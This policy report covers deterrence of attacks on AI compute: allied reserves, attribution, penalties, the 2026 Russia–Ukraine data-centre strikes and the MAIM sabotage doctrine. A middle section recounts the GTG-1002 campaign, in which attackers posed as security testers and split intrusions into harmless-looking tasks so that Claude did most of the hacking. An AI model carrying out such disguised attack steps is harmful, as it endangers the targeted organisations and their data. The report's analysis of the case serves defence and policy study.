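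European countries already buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, and a joint AI project could build on that. For example, Canada might contribute power, Japan chip-making equipment, and South Korea memory. Before construction starts, the partners should decide how to divide computing time, because the host country could otherwise take priority in a crisis. If they buy American chips, the US government can still restrict the supply.

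An access guarantee has to bind the supplier's government. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers in June, so a contract with the company alone would not have helped. A useful agreement might require 30 days' notice before access is cut off, let named hospitals and power companies keep using the current version of a model, and allow exceptions only for a specific danger that the supplier's government explains to its ally in confidence. A future president could ignore the agreement, but might hesitate if the ally also supplied something the United States needed, such as Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory.

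### Specialisation or self-sufficiency

Specialisation saves money because most allies are too small to do everything well. If one makes memory, another makes lithography machines and a third trains models, each can afford better factories and staff than if it tried to do all three. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, calls this approach "Collaborative Sovereignty" and argues that no country can build technological sovereignty alone (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). Israel gains from the arrangement. Mutual dependence does make a cut-off more harmful to whoever orders it, but it also means that an earthquake or blockade in one country can stop production in all of them.

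Self-sufficiency reduces that risk but is expensive. Suppose a country can rent frontier models for £200 million a year or develop its own for £2 billion a year, an extra £1.8 billion. If it faces a 10 per cent chance each year of an 18-day cut-off, it expects to lose an average of 1.8 days a year. Its own model would be worth the extra cost only if each lost day did at least £1 billion of damage. If cut-offs lasted a year, that threshold would fall to about £49 million a day.

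A fallback may be a better investment. If the country spent £50 million a year on an open-weight model and the computers to run it, and this prevented all of the damage, the spending would break even if 18-day cut-offs caused about £28 million of damage a day. In practice, the fallback would be slower or less capable, so it would prevent only part of the damage. Most allies should probably specialise in what they do well, keep a fallback for vital functions, and share the cost of anything more ambitious.

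### Who gets served first

In June, the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for American operators of critical infrastructure before foreign ones. Allies should expect the same sequence again unless they have agreed on a different one, because governments answer to their own voters. The Pentagon has arrangements with many allies to help fill each other's urgent defence orders, but these are not legally binding and do not cover how allies would divide AI chips for civilian uses such as hospitals.

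Suppose three allies share a reserve of 100 units of compute and request 150 in total. They could divide the reserve in proportion to their requests. Or they could first give each ally the minimum it needs to meet its continuity targets. If those minimums total 75 units, they could then divide the remaining 25 in proportion to the unmet part of each request.

| | Request | Minimum | Share in proportion to requests | Share with minimums first |
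|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally A | 80 | 30 | 53 | 47 |
| Ally B | 40 | 35 | 27 | 37 |
| Ally C | 30 | 10 | 20 | 17 |

The proportional rule leaves B eight units short of what its vital functions need, while A and C receive more than their minimums. Putting minimums first avoids this, but it rewards allies that exaggerate their needs. Each ally should therefore prove its minimum in a test that the others can watch. The three need another rule for when the reserve is smaller than the 75 units their minimums require. They could cover power, water and emergency care in all three countries first, and let ministers settle the rest. The ally that hosts the computers should hand over day-to-day control of the reserve to a joint team before a crisis, because once one begins, the host will be under the most pressure to keep everything for itself.

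## Identifying the attacker and choosing a penalty

A shared reserve of computers helps allies get through an attack, but it doesn't penalise the attacker. To do that, a government has to identify the attacker and choose a penalty that might change their behaviour. It usually needs its allies' help, and it should know from the start what would end the penalty.

### Six decisions in order

Suppose intruders break into the imaginary port again, but this time they wipe the scheduling system and ask for no ransom. The government suspects a hostile state. It should take six decisions in this order:

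1. Establish what happened. Investigators copy the disks before technicians wipe them, and rule out a faulty update or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, as in the Hugging Face breach.
2. Attribute the attack. Analysts report who carried it out, who ordered it, and how confident they are about each.
3. Decide what to make public. Ministers weigh the value of showing proof against the intelligence sources it would expose.
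4. Choose a penalty that fits both the harm and the analysts' confidence.
5. Coordinate with allies, so that the attacker cannot avoid the penalty by dealing with them instead.
6. Say what would end the penalty.

The steps overlap in practice, since an ally may hold the evidence that settles the second step. But a minister who names a culprit on the first evening pressures analysts to agree. A government that imposes sanctions without deciding what would end them may be unable to lift them later without looking weak.

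Coordinating penalties can take years. The EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020, partly over the NotPetya malware of June 2017. Allies can move faster when they only have to agree on a statement. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the February 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite network about 11 weeks later. Allies could save time by agreeing beforehand what evidence each member needs to see and which penalties each can legally impose.

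The condition for ending a penalty should be something the attacker can do and the allies can check. "Stop all hostile activity" fails both tests. "No intrusions into our ports for 12 months" is better, although a third party could fake an intrusion to keep the dispute going. Lonergan distinguishes deterrence, which tries to preserve the existing situation, from compellence, which tries to change behaviour that has already begun. The condition matters most for compellence, when the attacks are still under way, because a state that is told to stop needs to know what it would get by stopping.

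### How certain to be

Attribution means identifying which computers the attack came from, which people controlled them, and which government, if any, gave the order. Technical evidence is best for identifying the computers. Establishing whether a government gave the order usually takes intelligence, such as an intercepted message. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, so the useful question is whether the evidence is good enough for the action ministers are considering.

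Attackers can plant misleading evidence. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

A clue is stronger evidence against a suspect when others are less likely to have left it. Suppose analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain state attacked the port, and then find code that its hackers are known to use. If those hackers would leave such code 80 per cent of the time and anyone else only 20 per cent, the probability rises to 80 per cent. But if the code is freely available and others would leave it 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 57 per cent. AI models that can imitate a group's programming style would weaken this kind of evidence in the same way.

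The more drastic the penalty, the more certain the government should be that it has identified the attacker, because it can apologise for wrongly expelling a diplomat but can't undo a missile strike. If it acts in ten separate cases in which it is 80 per cent sure, it should expect to punish the wrong party about twice.

According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government can generally trace major cyber operations, often to a specific group, but finds it harder to offer credible proof in public, which lets attackers deny responsibility more easily. A government can partly solve this problem by showing allies the evidence in confidence and letting them make their own statements.

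### What Anthropic could establish about GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Attackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In a public report that November, it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

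The hackers told Claude they worked for a security company doing legitimate tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

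An AI company can see the instructions attackers type, which governments rarely can. Anthropic could use these to reconstruct the attackers' methods, targets and timing. It could not see who gave the attackers their orders, and it did not publish the evidence that linked them to the Chinese state. China denied involvement. Outside researchers complained that the report lacked the network addresses and file signatures they would need to check its claims or search their own systems. Anthropic also first reported that the attack made thousands of requests a second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several a second. The company may benefit commercially from showing that its models are powerful and that it catches misuse, though it also had to admit that spies had used its product.

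Most of the response came from Anthropic, which closed the accounts and improved its detection. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but by the end of 2025 no government had publicly announced sanctions or charges over the campaign. Losing accounts does little to hinder a state-backed group, because it can open new ones under other names or switch to an open-weight model.

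A company can make the next attack harder and supply evidence, but only a government can freeze assets or bring charges. The two should agree in advance which records the company will keep, how quickly it will hand them over and in what form, because a prosecutor may be unable to use a log that engineers have edited.

### The call for a declared policy

Gekker and colleagues want the United States to develop a strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging its AI. They find that no government office is in charge of extending existing deterrence policies to AI, and that most of the country's AI assets belong to private companies that do not know what help to expect.

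The strategy would have two parts. A detailed, largely classified plan would guide government departments on theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on the supply chain and coercion of staff. The government would also issue a short, deliberately less specific public statement to warn adversaries that such acts have consequences. Without this strategy, the United States would have to improvise after an attack and would face the risks of escalation without having had the chance to prevent it.

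The experts consulted for the paper ranked this strategy first in importance among all the priorities they considered. The group was small, with 14 people scoring the priorities at a workshop and seven others judging how hard each would be to carry out. If one of the 14 lowered a score by three points, the average would fall by about 0.2, which could be enough to swap two neighbouring items. The strategy is not among the experts' ten most cost-effective priorities. In that ranking, cost includes the effort of coordination, and this strategy would need agreement among several departments and the intelligence agencies.

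Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The conflicts matter more for the paper's recommendations on audits and security tests, which Irregular sells, than for a deterrence policy.

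An adversary can test a vague public warning a little at a time, like the child in Schelling's example who is told not to go in the water and starts by dipping his feet. A precise warning shows adversaries what they can do without crossing the line, and a government loses credibility if it fails to act when they cross it. Gekker and colleagues add that calling certain sites strategic assets may reveal that they are valuable and vulnerable. It may be best to describe the forbidden acts precisely and leave the penalties vague. For example, a government could say, "We will hold responsible any state that steals the weights of a frontier model," without committing ministers to a particular response.

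Allies also need to decide whose assets the policy covers. If saboteurs attack a British data centre that runs an American model for a Polish ministry, each of the three governments might wait for another to respond. Anyone judging a classified plan should ask whether it settles such cases, who may approve each penalty, and which penalties could be used within a week.

### The attacker's sum

Severe penalties may fail to deter a state that doubts it will be identified and punished. To use invented numbers, suppose a hostile state is considering stealing a frontier model. The theft would be worth 100 to it and has a 50 per cent chance of success, so the attempt is worth 50. The penalty would be 120. The state sees a 60 per cent chance that the victim will identify it and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the victim will impose the penalty. The expected penalty is 120 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 36, so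 the state still expects to gain 14 from the attempt.

This is the earlier formula for the value of an attack, with the chance of a penalty split into attribution (*a*) and follow-through (*f*). Ignoring the cost of the attempt, an attack pays if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the expected penalty:

*pG > a × f × F*

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Value of attacking |
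|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Penalty rises from 120 to 160 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Attribution rises from 60 to 80 per cent | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Follow-through rises from 50 to 70 per cent | 50 | 50.4 | −0.4 |
| Success falls from 50 to 30 per cent | 30 | 36 | −6 |

A penalty alone would have to exceed about 167 to deter this attacker. Better defences deter the attacker once they push its chance of success below 36 per cent, and they reduce its gain even if nobody identifies it.

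A harsher penalty can even weaken deterrence. Suppose ministers find the penalty of 160 so risky that the chance they impose it drops from 50 to 35 per cent. The expected penalty is then 33.6, less than the original 36. A modest penalty that a government is sure to impose may therefore deter more than a severe one that it probably won't impose.

### What the sum leaves out

An attacker acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. A government that can trace 80 per cent of attacks gains no deterrence from this if its adversaries think it can trace only 20 per cent. Lonergan adds that differences in strategic culture and individual psychology can distort such estimates. Publicising successful attributions helps correct low estimates but gives up some secrecy.

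The table also assumes a single attempt. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, a thief who can try three times has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the victim imposes only one penalty for the whole campaign, the expected gain of 66 exceeds the expected penalty of 36, and the attack is worthwhile again. Defenders therefore need to notice failed attempts and close the route that the thief used.

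The calculation also omits the penalty the state expects if it doesn't attack. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance of suffering the penalty of 120 anyway, because its rival might blame it for someone else's attack or keep old sanctions in place. Its expected loss without attacking is then 24. Attacking raises that loss to 36, so the threat offsets only 12 of the 50 the state would gain from the attack.

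This calculation of the attacker's gains and losses treats the state as a single person. The intelligence chief who obtains the stolen model may be promoted, while exporters lose money because of the sanctions. This favors penalties on the people who give the orders, although they may have little money abroad to freeze. The calculation also omits the harm to the country imposing the penalty, including from retaliation, which is often why it is uncertain whether that country will follow through.

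### Whether penalties have changed behaviour

Penalties are hard to study because the most successful threats never have to be carried out, so researchers mostly see cases in which deterrence failed. None of the studies below is about attacks on AI.

The largest collection of evidence is on economic sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged 34 per cent of 204 cases at least partly successful. Sanctions worked about half the time when the goal was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about a fifth of the time when it was to stop a military adventure. The political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others. His standard is stricter because he gives sanctions no credit for helping a military campaign. By either count, a government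 should not expect sanctions alone to stop a determined state.

Indictments may have helped reduce hacking in one case. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing commercial secrets, and in September 2015, under the threat of sanctions, China agreed not to support such theft. The security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the fall began around mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and President Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. None of the five officers has stood trial, though an indictment restricts where the accused can travel and makes detailed evidence public.

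Export controls work mainly by limiting what a rival can do, rather than by influencing its decisions. They also impose costs on the country that uses them. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues (2024) found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that American suppliers affected by controls on exports to China lost $130 billion in market value. Because controls are slow to lift and hard to tailor to one incident, they are poorly suited to answering a single attack.

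The evidence for cyber operations is discouraging. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine and Syria and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. They also found that hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble even responding to battlefield events. Wiping an attacker's servers may still interrupt its next campaign if the attacker has no spare servers.

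*The Cycle of Violence?* (David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman, 2008), one of the more careful studies of military reprisals, found that during the Second Intifada Israel responded predictably to deadly Palestinian attacks, but Palestinian attacks neither rose nor fell predictably after Israeli ones. Palestinian groups may have deliberately varied the timing of their attacks, and a state with cities and factories to lose may respond differently to reprisals.

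The entries on certainty and speed in this table are rough judgements.

| Penalty | Certainty needed | Time to take effect | Did it change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Moderate | Weeks to years | Sometimes, mostly for modest goals |
| Indictments | High, with evidence fit for a court | Months to years | Perhaps once, for a few years |
| Export controls | Low if they target a capability | Months to years | They limit means more than decisions |
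| Cyber operations | High | Days if prepared, otherwise months | Little sign of it in two wars |
| Military reprisal | Very high | Days | No consistent effect |

A sensible first response to the attack on the port might be a joint statement with allies, charges against any named officers, and sanctions on the companies that supplied them. The government can reverse these measures if the analysts turn out to be wrong. It should hold some penalties in reserve, because an attacker that has already suffered every available penalty has little reason to stop.

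### How Russia and Ukraine came to strike each other's data centres

In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine responded to attacks on its data centres by attacking Russia's. This is the closest available test of punishing an attack on compute with a similar attack, although it took place during a war.

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres and internet companies in September. On 23 September its attacks interrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Two days later a drone hit a Kyiv office building that contained a data centre, killing four people and injuring seven, according to Antena 3's *Rusia a început să atace centrele de date și furnizorii de internet* (2026). Russia confirmed that it had aimed at a data centre, which it said Ukrainian military intelligence used.

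The operator, Datagroup, kept its services running from backup sites it had prepared. Censor.NET's *Russia continues attacking data centres* adds that strikes in the preceding days had critically damaged at least six other internet and hosting companies. Russia hit Cosmonova on 26 September, forcing it to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both strikes. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026) reports that the next morning Russia struck a Kyiv data centre twice and injured three people, two of them children. On 30 September Russia announced a strike on another operator, De Novo.

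Ukraine replied on the night of 8 October with a drone attack on Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," President Zelenskyy said that day, according to Daily Sabah. Ukraine attacked two more Yandex sites within three nights.

| Yandex site | Night of the strike | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 8 October | About 12 megawatts | Stopped completely |
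| Kaluga | 9 October | 63 megawatts | Partly disabled |
| Vladimir | 11 October | About 40 megawatts | Stopped completely |

Ukraine later hit sites connected with the bank Sberbank, the internet company VK and the tax service. By the end of October it had struck data centres in six Russian regions, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026).

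### The damage at Yandex

The sites that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity. Most services were working again by 11 November, but The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cites an estimate from the newspaper Kommersant that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026.

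Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of the affected cloud data. It said the other 2.84 per cent was permanently lost because equipment was critically damaged and the customers had made no backups on its platform. The company said nobody who used its backup tools lost data. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since switched on backups by default for new virtual machines and opened a new cloud zone without disclosing its location. 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes* reports that, right after the second strike, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that excludes liability for outages caused by drones or shelling.

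Accounts of the company's three AI supercomputers conflict. Yandex says that those at two of the sites were undamaged and that it has moved them elsewhere, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*. The investigative outlet T-invariant, as summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), claims that all three are out of action indefinitely and that the cooling system drew in soot with the outside air, short-circuiting the servers. Both accounts may be partly right, since Yandex can't use the undamaged machines it moved until it reinstalls them. If T-invariant is right about the soot, a data centre near a likely target needs filters or a way to close its air intakes.

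Sanctions make the losses harder to repair. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia still had these chips despite export controls, but the controls made any damage to them lasting.

The strikes also forced Russia to spend more for the same services. Kommersant's sources estimated that customers already occupied nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud capacity, and Moscow reportedly had only about 50 megawatts of data centre capacity to spare. Sasovo and Vladimir together had about 52 megawatts. President Putin ordered private data centres to set aside 10 per cent of their capacity for the state to claim at 24 hours' notice, and some companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

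### Effects on civilians

In Russia the strikes interrupted payments, taxi bookings and food deliveries. The national railway's website had problems, and a state bus company near Moscow could not sell tickets online. One monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in a day, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. After the Vladimir strike, problems affected more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services, which many other companies use (UA.News, *Three Data Centers in One Week*, 2026). Taxi users in Armenia and Serbia also complained. Yandex reported no injuries at Kaluga or Vladimir.

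In Ukraine the attacks killed people, partly because some of the data centres were in city office buildings. They also disrupted services far away. Damage in Kyiv shut down electronic displays at bus stops in Lutsk, in the north-west. The foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, objected that warnings of incoming missiles depend on these networks.

Ukraine's digital services seem to have suffered less from each strike than Russia's. LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), a Ukrainian account, attributes this to Russia's greater centralisation and reports that strikes hit six of the 12 large data centres owned by Yandex, VK and Sberbank. Ukraine's network has many small operators, and much of its public infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud, which can move work to another country. This affects the choice of penalty, because a reply in kind does more damage when the other side has concentrated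 its services in fewer buildings.

### The disputed claims about bots

Traffic from Yandex's search engine fell to 0.4 per cent of its two-week high after Ukrainian drone strikes, according to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026). Many people on social media concluded that Ukraine had silenced Russia's propaganda accounts, and Zelenskyy suggested something similar. LB.ua cites Ukrainian analysts who recorded less activity from networks that spread messages against mobilisation and Zelenskyy.

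A bot is any program that sends requests automatically, and most are not malicious. The internet company Cloudflare found that nearly all the traffic missing from Yandex's search network had come from crawlers, the programs that index web pages (24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките* gives the figures). Before the strikes, bots sent 35.8 per cent of the requests Cloudflare saw from Russian addresses, close to the worldwide figure of 36.1 per cent.

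Yandex's cloud network had carried scans for security weaknesses and requests that looked like attempted attacks. But many bots moved to other hosts, according to Cloudflare's analysis, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. The same article found clear errors in a widely shared chart of posts supporting Germany's AfD party. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns.

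### When a data centre is a lawful target

The claims about bots would not make the strikes lawful even if they were true. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, says a data centre is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running military AI could meet the first condition, but hosting propaganda accounts alone would not. Joseph Jarnacki of the defence think tank RUSI thinks such strikes probably violate international humanitarian law. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* summarises both opinions from a Politico article.

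A site that serves both soldiers and civilians can meet both conditions. Even then, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both countries, requires the attacker to take precautions to reduce harm to civilians and prohibits the attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths and wrecked buildings clearly count as harm, but lawyers disagree about whether to count lost data and interrupted services, which were the main civilian losses in Russia.

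The protocol also forbids reprisals against civilian property. Ukraine therefore cannot justify hitting a civilian data centre by saying Russia did so first. It would have to show that each site had a military use. It might be able to argue this at Sasovo, because the data centre stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry and is under British sanctions. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the drones may have targeted the plant, the data centre or both.

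Russia claims that the sites it hits have military uses. Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) reports that Russia described De Novo as a main exchange point for internet traffic serving Ukraine's armed forces. These claims come from the Russian defence ministry and state media, and even if the building had a military user, the harm to civilians could still have been excessive.

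A government that wants to reply in kind should have lawyers review each potential target before an attack, so that the review is not rushed. It could also make it clearer which of its own data centres are civilian by keeping military work out of those that serve hospitals and banks, though this would make its military sites easier to identify.

### Did the strikes on Ukraine stop?

Russia was still hitting data centres in December. On the night of 2 December, its drones struck one in Dnipro that, according to the defence ministry, helped Ukraine's army process intelligence and satellite images (TASS's *IN BRIEF*). Two days later, Russia announced a strike on another in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv (Vesti.ru's *Армия России поразила в Киевской области ЦОД, задействованный в интересах ВСУ*).

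It is unclear whether the strikes became less frequent. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counted five data centres in the defence ministry's reports for October. For September, CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) and the Ukrainian reports together name at least seven operators. The apparent fall may not be real, because the figures come from different sources and depend on what the two sides chose to report. One of the October strikes also came early in the month, possibly before Ukraine had replied. A fairer test would count confirmed strikes per week before and after 8 October. Even a real fall might have other causes, since Ukraine has been moving digital infrastructure underground.

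Russia's commanders gave no sign of changing their minds. On 16 October, a week after the first Yandex strikes, the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that attacks on data centres were going to plan (Sputnik's *俄军10月打击5个乌克兰数据中心* (2026)). Scholars whom Lonergan cites argue that Russia sees deterrence as continuing during a war, so it may have seen its own strikes as a way to deter Ukraine.

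Attribution and follow-through, the two weak points in the attacker's calculation, were hardly a problem here, since Russia announced its strikes and Ukraine replied about two weeks after the worst of them. The penalty still did not stop the attacks. Perhaps Russia valued the attacks more than it minded the damage to Yandex, which hurt a company and its customers rather than the generals choosing the targets. Zelenskyy's remark about mirror-like responses implied that Ukraine would stop if Russia did, but it was not an offer with terms that Russia could accept.

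## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Ukraine struck Yandex's data centres in response to earlier attacks. A state might also attack an AI project that has not yet harmed anyone, because it fears what a rival could do with the finished system. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) expect this fear to produce a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would know that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage, so none would make one. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable.

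### From fear to restraint

The argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly invent weapons its rivals could not counter. It might locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile shield good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

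The danger could arrive quickly through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Suppose one AI is as good as a top researcher and 100 times as fast, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if the copies made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival that waited for proof of what the new AI could do might be too late to stop it.

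To act in time, the rival has to find the project. Satellites can spot a giant data centre, and at most companies spies could read the developers' messages through one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The rival can then choose from increasingly drastic actions:

1. Spying on the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the data, the model or the chips so that the finished AI disappoints. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developer may blame a bug.
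3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The leading state is expected to hold back and negotiate because it can foresee spending billions on a project that its rivals would disable before it was finished. The standoff is supposed to last years rather than decades, while states work out how to inspect one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think the other options are worse, because armed forces want the capabilities that a voluntary pause would forbid, and a crash American programme to reach superintelligence first would give China a reason to attack it.

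### Acting before the harm

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could retaliate after any nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead attack first, acting on its judgement of a rival's research rather than in response to an unmistakable nuclear strike. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

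*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this difference in a mathematical model. In its nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant each side is to strike first. In its race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, a worse potential disaster doesn't make states more cautious, because a state that waits cannot stop its rival from causing the disaster. The model assumes that the loser of the race cannot retaliate, whereas MAIM would let the state that is behind act while it still can.

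MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since sabotage keeps a state from building superintelligence but adds little punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try. They overlook what the state spends before the attack, though this may not be enough to deter it. Suppose the project costs 100 and superintelligence would be worth 2,000 to whoever gets it first. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of finishing first is above 5 per cent, so saboteurs would have to stop nearly every attempt.

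Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. They add that MAIM would still be useful if it only slowed such a state's project and steered it away from the riskiest methods. That is reasonable, but slowing and redirecting a project achieves less than preventing a bid for dominance.

### How likely is it to work?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the debate. It treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims. Each claim's probability is conditional on the claims above it being true.

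| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements. If each were ten points higher, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. The second claim also covers only attacks that take place. MAIM would work best if the United States held back before China attacked at all, so 25 per cent may be too low an estimate of the chance that the threat works.

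The United States and China seem to be only months apart in AI, which is one reason to doubt the first claim. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Delaney points out that even a superintelligent AI might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads could deter the AI's owner.

### Seeing the project

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because American companies are unlikely to keep its spies out. But influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might misread good intelligence. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could also surprise them.

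They could also attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose spies watch ten large projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. Suppose also that they recognise a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly raise the alarm over a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, half of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

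Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true but does not answer the objection, because a state that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a false alarm than a state in an ordinary race.

They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. An AI inspector, for example, could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreed limits. This is a better reply, but such inspectors are still speculative. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the remaining dispute between the two superpowers was how many on-site inspections to allow each year. They never settled it, and that summer they banned only tests in the air, in space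 and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Much AI research, like underground testing, is hard to detect that way.

### Deciding when a line has been crossed

Laboratories can automate AI research gradually. If AI does 40 per cent of a laboratory's research in January and two points more each month, it will do 90 per cent about two years later, and no single month will have stood out as the time to attack. Delaney notes that the United States could deliberately take advantage of this by adding chips and enlarging its training runs a little at a time.

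Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a clear enough line, and that deterrence often works without an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If all else fails, a first act of minor sabotage shows the other side that it has gone too far.

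Deterrence does not need a precise threshold, but the comparison with the power grid makes MAIM look more workable than it is. A state can easily avoid attacking a power grid and gains little from attacking one in peacetime, whereas an AI company approaches the uncertain threshold by improving its product and earns money from each improvement.

Full autonomy may also come too late to serve as the line. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. If a rival needed two months to confirm what was happening and one more to prepare an attack, it could stop a recursion that took a year but not one that took a month. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier lines. The second point is safer because it does not depend on a forecast, but inspections require the cooperation that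 MAIM is supposed to bring about.

### Moving the chips out of reach

A state that expects sabotage may hide its chips or spread them out. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this impractical for the largest projects. Building a data centre underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it afterwards.

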